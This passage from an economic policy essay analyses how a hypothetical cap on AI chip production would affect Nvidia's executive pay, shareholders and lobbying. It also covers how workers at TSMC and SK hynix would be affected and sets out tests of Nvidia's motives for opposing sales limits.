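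Nvidia's shareholders had a chance to act like universal owners in June 2026, but they rejected a proposal that the company should report the greenhouse gas emissions caused by customers using its products, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Shareholders Approve Simple Majority Voting Standard and Re-Elect Board*. They were willing to overrule the board on some matters, since at the same meeting they passed a proposal on voting rules that it had opposed. The emissions vote is only a rough guide to how they would treat AI risk. Some shareholders may have agreed with Nvidia that it already reported enough about the climate.

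### How a cap would affect Nvidia's managers

Nvidia set Huang's target pay for the financial year that ended in January 2026 at $35.5 million. Of that, $1.5 million was salary, $3 million was a cash bonus that depended on revenue, and $31 million was in shares. He would receive half of the shares if operating profit reached a goal, and the other half if Nvidia's three-year return to shareholders compared well with those of other S&P 500 companies. The four other top executives each had a target of $16 million, also mostly in shares, but they would receive half of their shares if they simply stayed at the company.

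These incentives would conflict under a cap that raised profit but lowered the share price. Suppose Huang had received the same package at the October 2026 peak of $243.37 a share, and a cap then permanently froze output and raised Nvidia's profit by 20%. At a cost of equity of 10%, each share would be worth about $130, or 47% less.

| Part of Huang's pay | No cap | Cap that raises profit by 20% |
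|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Cash bonus for revenue | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Shares for operating profit | $23.3 million | $12.4 million |
| Shares for three-year return | $15.5 million | none |
| Total | $46.3 million | $19.9 million |

Both columns assume that Nvidia beats its revenue and profit goals by enough to earn Huang the maximum, as it did that year. Without the cap, the share price stays the same and Nvidia's return ranks in the middle of the S&P 500. With the cap, its return falls into the bottom quarter, so Huang receives none of the shares tied to it. The revenue and profit goals would reward him for the cap, but his pay would still fall by more than half.

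That $26 million is far less than Huang would lose on shares he already owns. He and his family trusts had about 812 million shares in March 2026, not counting those held by a charitable foundation. A fall from $243 to $130 would cost them about $92 billion. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, would lose about $500 million on the shares she and her family trusts hold, which is more than 30 years of her target pay.

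The same cap would have cost Huang about $8 billion at the early December share price. If the cap had raised profit by 40% instead of 20%, he would have gained about $10 billion. His wealth gives him a very large interest in how a particular cap would affect the share price, but it doesn't make him an opponent of caps in general.

#### Can managers protect themselves?

Nvidia's board has shielded its executives' bonuses from a government decision before. In March 2025 it agreed to lower the goals for maximum pay automatically if the American government tightened export controls on the H20 chip. The government did so a month later, and the revenue goal dropped from $190 billion to $160 billion. Nvidia's revenue then reached $215.9 billion, so the executives would have received the maximum even under the original goal. The board could make a similar arrangement for an output cap, and executives'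 bonuses would then give them less reason to oppose it.

But the board can't restore the value of shares that executives already own. Nvidia also forbids them to hedge by buying contracts that pay out when the share price falls. They can sell most of their shares with permission. Huang must keep only ten times his salary in shares, or $15 million, and his stake was worth more than $100 billion even in early December. An executive who expected a damaging cap could sell before it arrived, if insider trading laws allowed it, but a founder who sold most of his stake would alarm other investors and give up much of his influence over the company.

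New share awards would lose less value than old ones. Nvidia sets an executive's award in dollars and divides it by a recent average share price, so after a 47% fall the same award would contain almost twice as many shares. A manager hired after the cap would have lost nothing, but could still gain if repeal raised the share price.

Ordinary employees have a similar interest in the share price. Paying staff in shares cost Nvidia $6.4 billion in the year to January 2026, 35% more than the year before. The top five executives' share awards that year were worth about $76 million, so almost all of the cost was for other employees.

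#### Workers who share in profits

TSMC rewards its staff mainly from profits. It set aside NT$206 billion in cash for 2025 bonuses and profit sharing, with half paid during the year and the rest due in July 2026. That equals 12% of its net income of NT$1,718 billion (TSMC, 2026). The profit-sharing half grew by 47% from 2024, almost exactly as fast as net income.

SK hynix agreed with its union in 2025 to put 10% of its yearly operating profit into bonuses. Ten percent of the third-quarter profit of 83.33 trillion won would be more than 8 trillion won.

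If a cap raised profits at TSMC and SK hynix, most of their workers would receive larger bonuses even if shareholders lost money. A union might then support the cap, or at least not campaign against it. But a cap on accelerators could easily leave the extra profit with Nvidia and reduce orders for the other two companies. Their workers, managers and owners would then all have the same reason to object. TSMC's senior managers also own shares, and chairman C.C. Wei's holding grew by 824,175 shares during 2025.

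### What chip companies have done about limits on sales

The chip industry responded mildly to the first broad American export controls. On 7 October 2022, as chip shares fell sharply, the Semiconductor Industry Association said it understood the aim of protecting national security. It asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and to work with other countries, but did not ask for the rules to be withdrawn (SIA, 2022). The association represents 99% of the American industry by revenue, including companies with very different interests.

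Nvidia became much more outspoken in January 2025, when it called the Biden administration's diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day of its publication. The Trump administration later repealed the rule.

Nvidia also opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other restricted countries. The company said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill in December 2025.

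The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft had supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have helped them get scarce chips. BlackRock and Vanguard are among the largest shareholders in Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, so companies with many of the same owners were lobbying on opposite sides. This suggests that managers rather than large funds decide what position a company takes on chip policy. It also shows that chip buyers may welcome a limit on sales if it leaves more chips for them, though an output cap would leave them fewer.

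The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly argued that building remote off-switches and secret access into chips would create openings for hackers. By December 2026 Huang was presenting Nvidia's own tracking technology to the Senate as a way to detect smuggling. A location check would hardly reduce legal sales, so the earlier resistance was probably more about customers' trust and Nvidia's control over its products than about lost growth.

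#### Lobbying in 2026

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026) reports that in September both companies were asking the Trump administration to remove or soften the China provisions in the 2027 defence bill. One of these was the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose original version would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to keep the industry able to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. Teter and his family trust held about 2.7 million Nvidia shares in March. At the early December price, a 1% rise was worth about $3.7 million to them, more than four times his yearly salary.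 His interests were closely aligned with the shareholders', though this doesn't prove that he lobbied for personal gain.

Nvidia's growth premium was about $750 billion in early December. If a cap threatened to remove all of it, spending $10.5 million on lobbying would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of the law passing by only one in 70,000. Nvidia would have a reason to lobby hard even if it expected a much smaller loss. The amount a company spends on lobbying is therefore very weak evidence of how much it thinks its shareholders would lose.

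Shareholders also don't need to organise if the company lobbies for them. An investor who owns 0.01% of Nvidia would pay the full cost of a personal campaign but get only 0.01% of the benefit. When Nvidia lobbies, all its shareholders share the cost in proportion to their holdings.

Nvidia's influence had weakened by December. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about smuggled chips and his relationship with a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records criticism from both parties. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told Huang that "profit will never come before patriotism", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting national security at risk for years to increase profits. Warren also promised to fight in the new Congress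 to rein in "unlimited development" of AI.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was considering new limits on chip sales that week. Even if shareholders have a strong interest in opposing a law, their company may be a poor advocate for them.

None of these statements and campaigns concerned a limit on production. Huang (2026) told the senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that America should have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He also wanted the world's AI systems to run on American technology. A worldwide output cap could allow the first aim if American buyers got enough of the permitted chips, but it would make the second harder because fewer chips would be available to buyers elsewhere.

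### Other reasons to oppose a limit

Nvidia might have opposed these rules for reasons besides its share price. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's view that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, build a protected market. Programs written for Nvidia's chips need extra work to run on a competitor's, so developers who start with Nvidia tend to stay with it. If Chinese developers learn to use Huawei's chips instead, Nvidia could also lose them permanently and later have to compete with Huawei in other countries.

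Spreading the cost of research over more chips seems a weaker motive. Nvidia spent about $9 billion on research, sales and administration in the October 2026 quarter, or 8 cents for each dollar of revenue. If it lost a tenth of its sales and kept spending the same amount, that figure would rise by less than one cent, which would hurt far less than losing the profit on those sales.

These motives overlap with concern for the share price, because Nvidia values customers and developers largely for the profits they will bring later. Nvidia has sought access to China even when it could sell all its accelerators elsewhere, and it accepted a deal that gave the American government 25% of its revenue from H200 sales there. A company interested only in this year's profit would have had little reason to do so. Nvidia may have wanted to protect its future sales or to hold off Huawei, and its behaviour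 fits both motives equally well.

Nvidia's response to a serious proposal for an output cap would help show whether it worried mainly about Huawei or about its own share price. If Huawei were the main worry, Nvidia should accept a worldwide cap that also limited Huawei, and oppose one that applied only to America and its allies. If it worried mainly about the share price, it would probably oppose either cap if higher chip prices were unlikely to make up for the lost growth.

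Offering Nvidia free production permits would be another test of its motives. The permits could make up for shareholders' losses, as the earlier calculation shows, but they wouldn't bring Nvidia more customers or developers. If the offer ended the company's opposition, money for shareholders was probably its main concern. The timing of opposition might also indicate the motive. Managers who care most about the share price should have resisted a freeze much harder in October 2026, when the growth premium was over half of the price, than in early December. The threat from Huawei hardly changed in those two months.

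Public statements would be less useful than any of these tests. A chief executive who opposed a cap because it would make shareholders poorer would probably give Congress a different reason, such as that the cap would help China.

### Selling instead of fighting

A shareholder who dislikes a cap can sell, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require persuading anyone. Investors already sell for ordinary reasons. After SK hynix's shares more than doubled in the first months of 2026, pension funds were expected to sell some of them and buy more of SK Square, according to Daum's *SK Square nearly triples as SK hynix stake drives rally*.

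But owners avoid the loss only if they sell before other investors take the cap seriously, and some owners can't sell. Index funds have to keep Nvidia as long as it stays in the index, and SK Square has to keep nearly all of its SK hynix shares.

Selling can also increase the pressure on managers. If investors sell Nvidia shares because they fear a cap, the price falls before Congress votes, and Huang and his colleagues lose money on every share they keep. They would then have a strong reason to lobby against the bill even if no shareholder asked them to.
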